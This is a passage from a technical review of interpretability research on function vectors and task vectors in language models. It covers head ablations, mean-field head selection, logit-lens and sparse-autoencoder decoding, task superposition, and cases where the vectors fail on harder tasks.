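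These ablations are good evidence that few-shot performance depends on the heads, but weaker evidence that it depends on the function vector, since ablating a head removes everything it does. In Pythia 2.8B, ablating the function-vector heads hurt accuracy, as in the other models, but adding function vectors to shuffled prompts did not restore most of the accuracy lost to shuffling. Heads can evidently be necessary even when the sum of their average outputs is a poor substitute for the demonstrations.

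In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training. Function-vector heads did not appear until around step 16,000, so something other than mature function-vector heads must have produced the early gains. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help models develop function-vector heads, because they saw induction heads turn into function-vector heads during training but never the reverse. They did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

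### How single demonstrations add up

A function vector averaged over 100 prompts cannot show how the model assembles the task from the few demonstrations in one prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied this mainly in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They defined a vector v for a single prompt by summing the outputs of the function-vector heads at its last token. To find the contribution of demonstration i, they let the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query, which gave a vector v_i. They then fitted

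v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

with the same weights for a whole batch of prompts. The sum matched the true vector closely. Their mean cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was at least 0.925, and the fit explained at least 87.5% of the variance. Injecting the reconstructed vector into zero-shot prompts also recovered most of the true vector's effect.

Some of this additivity comes from the architecture, because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens. But each head could have weighted the demonstrations differently in each prompt, so it is surprising that one weight per position was enough here for all heads and prompts.

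Some demonstrations are ambiguous. "Put → put", for example, fits both the past tense and plain copying, while "go → went" fits only the past tense. Wang and colleagues made prompts with about two ambiguous demonstrations for each clear one, and compared the normal model with a version in which the demonstrations could not attend to one another. In a past-tense task with ten demonstrations, three of them clear, the clear ones received 32% of the function-vector heads' attention to demonstrations in the restricted version, close to the 30% expected from an equal split. In the normal model they received 61%. Earlier layers apparently pass information between demonstrations, and the function-vector heads then concentrate on the ones that identify the task.

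Seeing other demonstrations could improve the vector by changing where the heads attend or what they copy. Wang and colleagues switched each change on and off separately and measured how well the resulting vector worked. The change in attention usually helped more, and more consistently, while the change in content sometimes made the vector worse.

The task vector from a single prompt depends on which demonstrations the prompt contains and how informative they are. How much it depends on the query varies by task. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the signal that directs the last token's attention with one from a run that had either unrelated demonstrations or a different query. On most ambiguous tasks, the unrelated demonstrations did more damage. On capitalisation tasks the query mattered more, presumably because the word itself determines whether capitalisation can change it. On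 the other ambiguous tasks, the heads favoured demonstrations that identified the task, whereas a nearest-neighbour method would favour those most like the query. All of the tasks mapped one word to another, so this preference may not hold where examples similar to the query are more useful.

### Heads that work against the right answer

Summing only the most helpful heads also hides any that make the right answer less likely. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for such heads among the task-sensitive ones in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as A if the digits add up to more than 7, and then a fifth pair for the model to label. One family of rules compared the digits or their sum with a threshold or with each other, and the other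 used divisibility.

Han-yu Wang first selected heads whose direct contribution to the correct label was large or depended on the demonstrations' labels. Wang then used pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules to measure how far each head alone moved the model towards the answer under the right rule. Heads that moved it at least 5% of the way counted as writers, and heads that moved it at least 5% in the opposite direction counted as cancellers. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified in both families.

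The clearest result came from Pythia 410M on the threshold rules, with 500 new prompts. Zeroing the writers' outputs reduced the odds of the correct label by about a fifth, and zeroing the cancellers' outputs raised them by about a third. Zeroing both barely changed the odds, so testing the two groups only together would have made these heads seem to do nothing.

Removing the cancellers also improved accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. This evidence is less reliable than it looks, because the models could barely do the tasks, starting at only 55 to 61% accuracy with two possible answers. Also, when Han-yu Wang replaced the writers' outputs with their averages instead of zero, accuracy on the divisibility rules rose by 4 to 9 points in all three models, although these heads are supposed to support the right answer. The changes in probability were more consistent,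 with the two groups having opposite effects under both kinds of ablation.

A head's role can also change with the task. In Pythia 410M, the heads that acted as cancellers on the threshold rules supported the right answer on antonyms. The AIE averages each head's effect over tasks, so a head that helps on most tasks could be included in the function vector even if it works against the right answer on one of them. Whether this happens in practice is unknown, because the study did not choose its heads by AIE.

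### Choosing heads by their departure from average behaviour

The AIE is expensive because each head needs its own run on every corrupted prompt. For GPT-J, with 448 heads, 18 tasks and 25 prompts per task, that comes to about 200,000 runs. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, proposed a cheaper method. From ordinary text, they estimated how much attention each head usually pays from one kind of token to another, and used this to predict its typical output at, say, a colon. They call this prediction the mean field. For prompts in which a colon precedes the answer, a head's deviation is

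r_j = (average output of head j at the final colon, over the task's prompts) − (mean-field prediction for a colon)

The method selects the heads with the longest r_j. Once the mean field is available, it needs one run per prompt and no corrupted prompts. The experimenter can then inject either the heads' raw average outputs, as in the original method, or the deviations.

Adler and colleagues tried all four combinations on six tasks in Gemma-2-2B, using ten heads each time. The table gives the share of 120 zero-shot queries that the model answered correctly.

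| Task | AIE heads, raw outputs | AIE heads, deviations | Mean-field heads, raw outputs | Mean-field heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

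Neither way of choosing heads is better overall. The mean-field heads were useless for capitals but much better for French. Using deviations improved results with the AIE heads on every task except capitals, where they already did well. The improvement probably comes from subtracting what those heads add at any colon. The original method, shown in the first column of results, failed almost completely on two of the six tasks.

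The two methods shared only two or three of their ten heads, and the mean-field heads were in earlier layers. Both sets still gave good vectors for antonyms and past tenses. A vector that works is therefore weak evidence that its heads carry the task, since a largely different set may work just as well. In GPT-J, the methods shared four to seven heads, and their vectors worked equally well. The overlap can be even smaller with other criteria. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports almost none between heads with a high AIE and heads that encode a task as an abstract concept.

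Adler and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters. With the deviation vector for capitals, it answered all 120 queries with a capital city, but almost never the right one. The vector conveyed what kind of answer to give without making the model look up the particular country's capital, a partial effect that accuracy alone would not have shown.

### A stress test for the role of a head

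Researchers often describe a head as carrying a task when removing it impairs performance, a probe can read the task from it, and restoring its output recovers performance. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asked whether the output of a head that meets these three criteria also carries the task into another prompt. The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with prompts covering arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

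One head in Qwen's first layer looked very promising. It ranked first among five heads whose removal cut the probability of the correct answer to clock-time questions by a factor of about 6.5, against at most 1.6 for other kinds of question. Probes could decode the task from it, and restoring its normal output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. When Quirke inserted its output from a prompt that required adding times into one that required subtracting them, the answer that addition would give became about 3.4 times as likely, which looks like a successful transfer.

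In the control experiment, the inserted output came from a prompt with the same operation as the target, and the corresponding probability rose even more, by a factor of about 3.8. So the head was carrying broad information about the source prompt, not anything specific to addition. Quirke reports seven other heads or sets of heads that were needed while the model read the prompt. All had passed the first three tests, but none transferred the operation. Some had almost no effect in the new prompt, and others did no better than the controls.

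A failed transfer could mean that the method is too weak to detect transfer, so Quirke also tested the method with a function vector. In Qwen, a vector taken from demonstrations raised success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt did not specify which comparison to make, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. Hendel and colleagues' patched vectors usually did override the prompt, but those vectors replaced the whole hidden state, whereas Quirke added a vector to a state that already contained the competing instruction.

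The stress test does not refute the work on function vectors. Quirke chose heads by how much damage removing them caused, not by their AIE, and most of the prompts asked for an operation directly instead of demonstrating it. Only about eight of the 15 model-task combinations went through the full transfer test, with 25 items per task. The negative results also lack a matching positive control, because nobody has shown that this method can detect a head that overrides an explicit instruction in a real model.

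## Reading what the vectors contain

Inserting a task vector into a model shows how the vector affects the model's behavior, but not whether a person could identify the task by examining the vector. If people could read these vectors, they could check which task a model had inferred before it gave an answer. Researchers have tried translating the vectors into words and splitting them into simpler features. They have also compared vectors produced by different kinds of prompts for the same task, to see whether a vector represents the task itself or the task as presented in a particular prompt.

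### Turning vectors into words

Hendel and colleagues found words such as "translate" in task vectors with a version of the logit lens, which a pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. It applies the model's final step to a hidden state h from an earlier layer:

scores = Norm(h) · W_U

Norm is a rescaling, and the unembedding matrix W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The method needs no training. However, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, points out that it assumes intermediate states lie in the same vector space as the output vocabulary. If the middle layers encode information differently, the lens can return nonsense even though the information is there.

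Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected steering to fail on tasks where the lens could not find the answer. The experiments covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, plurals, colours of objects and first letters of words. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each task, Nadaf averaged the last token's hidden state over 15 prompts with demonstrations and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without any. Nadaf calls the result a function vector, although it comes from the whole hidden state rather than selected heads.

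Nadaf added each vector to prompts without demonstrations and recorded the best accuracy over all layers and strengths. Separately, Nadaf applied the lens to prompts without the vector and checked whether the first token of the right answer was among the top ten at any layer. Each method counted as successful above 10%. Of the 72 combinations of model and task, both methods succeeded in 58, only steering in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one. So the lens usually did find the answer, but most of the disagreements went against the prediction. The gaps were sometimes very large:

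| Model and task | Accuracy with the vector | Logit lens, top ten | Trained neural network, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, first letter | 0.960 | 0.047 | 0.493 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base, country to capital | 0.880 | 0.056 | 0.396 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct, first letter | 1.00 | 0.081 | 0.912 |

The steering figures seem to come from the most favourable phrasing. Averaged over eight phrasings, the vector for capitals reached 0.665 in base Llama.

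The scoring also favoured steering. A steered answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, whereas the lens had to find the word's first token at a single position. On the first-letter task, any short output containing the letter would pass, even a repetition of the input word. Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs of base Llama, where it found the capital at most 7.8% of the time at any layer. At the last layer, the lens reads the model's own next-token prediction. If Nadaf included that layer, as in the runs without steering, much of the gap between steering and lens accuracy must come from the scoring and not from information the lens cannot read.

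Projecting the vectors themselves gave clearer results. Some vectors steered the model to produce past tenses, plurals and Spanish translations with over 90% accuracy, yet their 50 highest-scoring tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aber". In every model, correct answers made up on average no more than 3.5% of the top 50. Todd and colleagues had seen much the same on six tasks, and Nadaf's results support their conclusion that function vectors do not push the model directly towards particular answers. Nadaf's vectors might still contain a description of the task. Nadaf counted only answers, so a word like "translate" would have counted as a miss.

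To test whether the lens had failed only because the middle layers use a different code, Nadaf trained a correction for each layer that rescaled and shifted every number in the hidden state. It closed one gap out of 14 (the paper's main comparison counts ten). This correction could not undo a rotation, so Nadaf also trained a small neural network to find the answers, and it succeeded in five of the ten cases. Because such a network can score well by learning which answers are common, Nadaf trained a second one on randomly reassigned answers and counted only how far the first exceeded it. For object colours, the first network put the right colour in its top ten 82 to 88% of the time, but the second did so 88 to 99% of the time, so the first network's high score is not evidence that it found the colours in the hidden state.

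In the other five cases, no decoder found the answer. Three of these involved object colours, where the control scored so high that the first network could hardly have beaten it. With at most 95 input-output pairs per task, a network may also have had too little data to learn the code. A decoder's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

### Splitting vectors into features

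Single words may be the wrong units for describing an operation. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns its own units from a large sample of a model's activations. It approximates a hidden state x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction that the network has learned, and nearly all of the strengths f are zero. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly.

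Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used this method mainly on Gemma 1 2B, a Google model with 18 layers. They built task vectors by averaging the hidden states of arrow tokens at layer 12. When they passed these vectors through the autoencoder, more than ten features were active per vector on average, most of them irrelevant, and the reconstructed vectors worked noticeably less well. This is partly because the autoencoder was trained on individual hidden states, and an average of many states is a different kind of input.

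Their solution, task vector cleaning, keeps the learned directions but adjusts the strengths. It starts from the autoencoder's own strengths θ, builds a vector from them, and adds it to the arrow in a batch of zero-shot prompts. It then changes θ by gradient descent to reduce

loss = −log p(correct answers) + λ Σ |θᵢ|

The second term pushes strengths towards zero unless they help with the answers, and a larger λ leaves fewer features. In Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models, cleaning removed 50 to 80% of the active features and preserved most of the vectors' effect. Cleaned vectors often worked better than the originals, which is a reason for caution. The procedure selects features that can produce the right answers, so it may change what the original vector contained.

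Kharlapenko and colleagues call some of the remaining features task-execution features. In ordinary text, these are most active just before the model would complete the task. For example, the antonym feature activates on "and" in "hot and cold". In prompts with demonstrations, about 90% of these features' total activation fell on the arrows. Adding one such feature to a zero-shot prompt usually helped with one task or a few related ones. Several translation tasks shared a general feature, and the particular language was apparently encoded separately.

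Task-detection features respond when a task has just been completed, and about 97% of their activation fell on the outputs of demonstrations. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested these features by putting a fake input-output pair before the query and adding a feature to the pair's output. This also made the model better at the corresponding task.

The two kinds of feature suggest how a model gets from examples to an answer. In "hot → cold", a detection feature for antonyms is active at "cold" by layer 11. Attention heads carry this information to the next arrow, where they and the MLPs activate the execution feature at layer 12. The later layers produce an antonym. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the link between detection and execution features by ablating the detection features while keeping every head's attention weights fixed. For most tasks, the matching execution features became much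 less active. Because the attention weights were fixed, the effect must have come from a change in the information the heads carried. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

This is only a partial account of the mechanism. When Kharlapenko and colleagues kept about 500 nodes (features at particular kinds of token) and removed the rest from the layers they examined, the model retained about 60% of its performance, measured from a baseline with all the nodes removed. They searched only layers 10 to 17, partly because their estimates of each feature's effect were poor in earlier layers. Subtracting features from the arrows of full prompts also had much less specific effects than adding them, and subtracting features unrelated to a task could damage performance on it too. The evidence that these features can trigger a task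 is therefore better than the evidence that the model depends on them in particular.

### Do instructions and demonstrations give the same vector?

A prompt can also specify a task with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". If a function vector represents the task itself, an instruction and a set of demonstrations should produce similar vectors. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues tested this on 50 datasets in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), mainly with base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

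They selected heads in the same way as Todd and colleagues, but an instruction has no example outputs to shuffle, so they replaced the instruction with text to which the model assigned a similar probability. The replacement was a random sequence of tokens, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. The vectors built from instructions raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They worked much better in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

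The 20 heads selected for instructions and the 20 selected for demonstrations had seven in common in both 3B models and four in both 8B models. Davidson and colleagues conclude that most of the heads are distinct. But Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, and an overlap of four suggests some shared mechanism.

If the vectors contain different information, adding both should help more than adding either one. It did in most models. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked just as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention rather than extra information.

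Davidson and colleagues built some vectors from the heads selected for instructions, using those heads' average outputs on demonstrations, and others from the heads selected for demonstrations, using their average outputs on instructions. Both kinds worked less well than ordinary function vectors, but the first usually worked better than the second. Heads that matter for instructions therefore seem to play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, and heads that matter for demonstrations seem to contribute even less to following instructions.

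Instruction-tuning seems to teach a model to produce an instruction vector more than to respond to one. When Davidson and colleagues added instruction vectors from tuned models to the corresponding base models, three of the base models became substantially more accurate, nearly matching their tuned versions. In the Llama-3.2 base models, the vectors had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

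### Heads that cause the behaviour and heads that stay the same

Some changes to a prompt's wording have little effect. In base Llama, Nadaf's antonym vectors reached an accuracy of 0.738 with the phrasing they came from and 0.744 with other phrasings. But every phrasing named the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the prompt itself supplied part of the information. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson made larger changes. They presented each of seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect, in open-ended English prompts, in open-ended prompts involving another language, and as multiple-choice questions. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

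Opiełka and colleagues scored every attention head in two ways. The first was the average indirect effect, the measure used to build function vectors. The second, representational similarity analysis, measures whether a head's output depends on the relation regardless of the format. For each head, they computed the similarity between its outputs for every pair of 1,050 prompts, then compared these similarities with an ideal pattern of 1 for pairs that share a relation and 0 for all others. A head scores highly if its output for antonyms in a multiple-choice question resembles its output for antonyms in open-ended French, and differs from its output for plurals in either format. They call the sum of the outputs of the top heads on this second measure a concept vector.

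The two rankings had few of their top heads in common:

| Model | Shared among top 5 | Shared among top 20 | Shared among top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The rankings of heads by causal effect and by abstract information are weakly but positively related, though different heads are at the very top of each. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 heads in the two rankings had 28 in common, while two random sets of 100 would share about ten.

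Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (their directions had almost nothing in common) when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice questions. Patching between the formats still worked in one direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, Opiełka and colleagues took average head outputs from multiple-choice prompts and inserted them into corrupted open-ended English prompts. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. Patching from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice questions had almost no effect, with a maximum of 0.02. Nadaf also found that the angle between vectors is a poor predictor of their effects. Once the task was known, the similarity of two vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in how well they transferred.

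Opiełka and colleagues then compared function and concept vectors in prompts that gave three examples of one relation followed by two of English-to-French translation. Without intervention, models tend to continue with the translation. The aim was to steer them back to the first relation. For the query "salty" in Llama 3.1 70B, the tokens that gained the most probability were:

| Prompts that supplied the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
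|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The fragments "su" and "dou" presumably begin the French words "sucré" and "doux". The opening bracket starts each answer in the multiple-choice prompts. The function vector therefore carried the format and language as well as the relation, while the concept vector mostly carried the relation. In another test, concept vectors from English prompts made the model produce Spanish antonyms when the surrounding examples were in Spanish.

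Across other queries and relations, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. But concept vectors did almost nothing in zero-shot prompts, so they seem able to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests but not to introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them, so these results may not reflect the vectors' normal role.

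A vector can therefore be decodable, causal or invariant without having the other two properties, so each property needs its own test. Most of the prompt markers that Li and colleagues tested revealed the task but could not trigger it. Nadaf's vectors caused the right behaviour even when their projections were unintelligible. Function vectors are causal but change with the format, whereas concept vectors change much less but cannot start a task alone. A monitoring tool that reads the task from concept heads could correctly identify the relation in a prompt and still fail to predict what the model will do with it.

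### When a prompt mixes several tasks

All of these experiments assume that the model is doing one task, but a prompt can contain demonstrations of several. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models 20 examples of each of several tasks in random order. In one prompt, the answers to sums were written in digits, English, French or Spanish. For the query "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11. The paper calls this task superposition. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B also divided their predictions between tasks, though rarely in proportion to the number of examples of each task.

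A model can split its probability between the answers to two tasks without having been trained on prompts that mix them. In one experiment, a model with 86 million parameters was trained to copy a character from a particular position in a string, and each training prompt used only one position. When a later prompt contained equal numbers of examples of copying the second character and the sixth, the model gave each of the two answers a probability of about a half.

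Xiong, Cai and colleagues extracted task vectors from mixed prompts in Llama-3 8B and plotted them on two axes chosen to separate the individual tasks. Vectors from prompts with two tasks lay roughly on the line between the vectors for each task alone, and those from equal mixtures of three tasks lay near the middle. The plot leaves out most of the vector, but the result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of contributions from the individual demonstrations.

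Xiong, Cai and colleagues next tested whether mixing the vectors was enough to mix the behaviour. They combined the vectors for two tasks,

v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂

and patched v into a prompt that contained only the query. With λ between 0 and 1, the model gave some probability to both answers, as it did with mixed demonstrations. But the probabilities followed λ less closely than they followed the actual proportion of examples, and more probability went to irrelevant outputs. With translation of numbers into German and Italian, the irrelevant outputs together took a large share, although the two correct translations were usually still the most likely individual answers. A weighted average of task vectors therefore reproduces only part of what a mixed prompt does.

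Yan and colleagues describe such mixtures with a more general equation:

h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + … + βₖθₖ + ν

Here h is the hidden state, μ is an average over all tasks, each θ is the vector for one task, and ν encodes the current token. The weights β are non-negative and sum to one. If the model follows the Bayesian account, each β should be close to the probability of its task given the prompt. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers, but the weights in an instruction-tuned language model also changed in roughly this way as evidence about a persona accumulated.

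On this reading, a mixed vector represents uncertainty about which task to do, and the model need not be carrying out several tasks in any lasting sense. This fits a finding by Xiong, Cai and colleagues, who report that once a model has generated one token of an answer, it tends to continue with a single task. If the first token belongs to the French answer, for example, the remaining tokens usually complete it.

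## Tests on harder and more varied tasks

People ask language models to do more than produce antonyms, capitals and past tenses. Several groups have since tested task vectors on arbitrary rules, everyday instructions and answers with several parts. The vectors often failed, even though the same models could do the tasks from demonstrations.

This kind of failure is hard to interpret. The model may have no single representation of the task and instead use information spread across many tokens and layers. Or it may have one that the experimenter missed by taking the state from the wrong token, inserting it in the wrong place or losing information through averaging. Accuracy would be equally low in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence.

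### Rules that one example cannot teach

In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared knowledge tasks, such as naming capitals, with categorisation tasks that follow an arbitrary rule. In one categorisation task, the model has to label a string 1 if it has more than five characters and 0 otherwise. A prompt might read "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is".

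A single demonstration is nearly enough for naming capitals, because "China is Beijing" identifies a relation the model already knows. LLaMA 7B scored 68% after one demonstration and 86% after four. On strings made of the letters a and b, it scored 37% after one and 79% after eight. In this task, no single example is enough to determine the rule. For example, if a rule labels words by length, and "cat" is labeled 0 and "monkeys" 1, then label 1 could start at four, five, six or seven letters. A five-letter query would get a 1 under two of these rules and a 0 under the other two. Only further examples with five and six letters settle the cutoff, and the model must also work out that length is what counts. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) reports that the number of examples needed to rule out every competing concept varied between sequences of examples, even when the concept was the same.

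A model may be able to store a rule in one vector even if it needs several examples to learn it. The rule "longer than five characters" is compact once the model has worked it out, and Wang and colleagues found that the contributions of separate demonstrations add up to one function vector, at least on tasks that map one word to another. But a model could also use a nearest-neighbour method instead of a rule, keeping each labelled example at its own position.

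Zheng and colleagues tested this with two kinds of patch. The first, the usual method, moves the state of the last "is" into a prompt that contains only a query. They call this state a global task vector. The second moves the states of the label words (the 0s and 1s, or the names of the capitals) into the matching positions of a prompt with the same number of demonstrations but random answers. They call these states local task vectors. The table gives the best accuracies for LLaMA 7B.

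| Task | Real demonstrations | One vector, from one prompt | One vector, averaged over prompts | Label words, from one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a string of a's and b's | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Length of a string of random letters | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Digit is 5 or more | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| For a pair (x, y), y is at least x (16 examples) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
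| Country to capital | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Antonyms | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Person to religion | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

A single vector works for capitals and antonyms, but on the categorisation tasks it often does little better than guessing, which would score about 0.5. The label words do better than the single vector on all four rules, though only slightly on the last, and they usually recover only part of what the demonstrations provide.

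However, this comparison favours the label words. They go into a prompt full of 0s and 1s, which shows the model what kind of answer to give, while the single vector has to supply that information as well as the rule. When the single vector failed, the model often answered with neither 0 nor 1, which Zheng and colleagues counted as an error. So a score near 0.5 does not necessarily mean the model was guessing. A model that gave a valid label 70% of the time, and chose correctly in 70% of those cases, would score 0.49 even though it had picked up some of the rule. It would be fairer to patch the single vector into the same prompt with random labels.

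The pattern also varies between models. In Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, an averaged single vector scored 0.78 on the digit rule and 0.80 on the pairs, better than the real demonstrations. In Pythia 12B, a single vector scored 0.72 on strings of a's and b's, compared with 0.59 for the label words. One vector can therefore carry a categorisation rule in some models, so the task alone can't explain its failure in LLaMA 7B. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of patch works consistently and that they do not know why.

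Their ablations leave the prompt in place, so they avoid the problems of patching. On capitals, erasing the states of the answer words did not reduce accuracy until all of them were erased. On the string task, accuracy fell gradually as more were erased, so the demonstrations of a categorisation rule are evidently not interchangeable. But accuracy would also fall gradually if the model later combined the demonstrations into one vector, since each erasure would remove some of the evidence about where the boundary lies.

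In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues edited the label words' representations to remove the directions that encoded the length of each example string. Doing this in the early layers badly hurt performance, but doing it from about layer 13 of LLaMA 7B onwards had very little effect. A simple nearest-neighbour method would need those lengths until it had finished comparing the examples with the query. Zheng and colleagues conclude that by the middle layers, the label words hold something more abstract than the examples. Calling each of these representations a complete task vector would be an overstatement, though, because a single example does not determine the rule.

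*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) offers some further support from Llama-3.2-3B. Cheng and Zhang took the states of all the output words from demonstrations of capitalisation and patched them into demonstrations of repeating a word. The model switched to capitalising in 94% of 50 cases. The average over 56 pairs of tasks was only 16.7%, with ten test inputs for most pairs. Patching a single position never worked, which they take as evidence that the task is distributed across positions. But they tried the last token of the demonstrations and the first token of the query, not the token just before the answer, where Hendel and colleagues had found their vectors.

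### Three thousand everyday tasks

The tasks in these studies are still artificial. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, started from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions such as rewriting a sentence with a hyperbole. They used Qwen models to select suitable instructions and write at least 30 input-output pairs for each, producing 3,096 tasks. In each test, they extracted a task vector from Llama-3-8B while it processed a prompt with seven pairs, then patched the vector into a zero-shot prompt. Many of the tasks have no single correct answer, so a language model scored the outputs from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness.

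On a sample of 1,000 tasks, the vectors worked best at layer 15 of 32, in line with earlier results. But even there, the average mark for correctness was below 3 out of 10. Instructions beginning with "convert", "classify" or "analyze" showed a clear peak at this layer, while those beginning with "edit" or "describe" scored about the same at every layer. A few outputs give a better idea of the range:

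| Task and input | With the vector | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into French a sentence beginning "The novel explores" | A fluent sentence beginning "Ce livre explore" ("This book explores") | The same, but beginning "Le roman explore" |
| Choose a topic for "World Cup football results" | Sports | Sports |
| Categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark" | The three words in various orders | "Banana: Fruit, Pen: Writing Instrument, Shark: Animal" |
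| Label the parts of speech in "We love to travel in the summer." | The same sentence, unlabelled | A label after each word |

Length alone does not explain the failures, because the French sentence has twelve words. Once the model has started in French, the words it has already written lead it to continue in French. Labeling parts of speech requires the model to alternate between copying a word and classifying it, and one intervention at the start may not be enough for that.

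The vectors also scored higher for format than for correctness. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that a model may represent the task as choosing a category but fail to retrieve what the categories mean. A milder form of this may have occurred in GPT-2 small, which answered with capitals of the wrong countries.

These results cover one model and use the same layer for every task. Some tasks may have scored low because a different layer would suit them better, and the scores depend on another model's judgement. The average is therefore evidence that a standard method does not work very well on ordinary instructions, but much weaker evidence about what Llama-3-8B represents.

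### One task in six steps

To see where the missing information might be, Tikhonov and colleagues built a task with separable parts. The input is a car advertisement, and the output lists three facts from it in a fixed format called JSON. For a red Rolls-Royce Cullinan located in Sydney, the model should write

{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}

The prompt has seven demonstrations, the last of which might describe a green car in Berlin. Tikhonov and colleagues saved the layer-15 state of every token in that demonstration's output. In a separate run on the new advertisement alone, they replaced the state at each output token with each of the saved states in turn and checked whether the model predicted the right next token.

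Inserting the state of the colon just before "green" at the colon after "color" made the model write "red". The state worked like an instruction to find the colour in the advertisement, rather than carrying over the answer "green". Likewise, the state of the colon before "Berlin" led to "Sydney". States from the punctuation before "color", "city" and "model" produced those names. The state of the arrow, where the usual method looks for a task vector, did not have this effect.

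They then repeated the test on 100 pairs of prompts and measured the average probability of the correct token:

| Token to predict | No vector | Vector from the arrow | State from the matching token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

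The vector from the arrow made practically no difference. The city and model were easier to predict without help because the output already contained completed entries to imitate.

The three names are weak evidence for task vectors. They are the same in every demonstration, so a patched state may only encode the next word, such as "color". The values are stronger evidence because the right answer never appeared in the prompt that supplied the state.

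Tikhonov and colleagues considered two explanations for such failures: noise might hide the necessary information in the arrow's state, or the information might not be there. They favour the second. The experiment shows that usable states exist at later tokens, so the standard method took its state from the wrong position for most of the task. But this does not prove that the arrow's state lacks the information, because the information may be there in a form that later layers cannot use from that position. A model could also reasonably leave the later steps until they come up, rather than store all six at the arrow, because in an ordinary prompt it can still consult the demonstrations when it reaches "city".

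### Identifiable and transferable tasks

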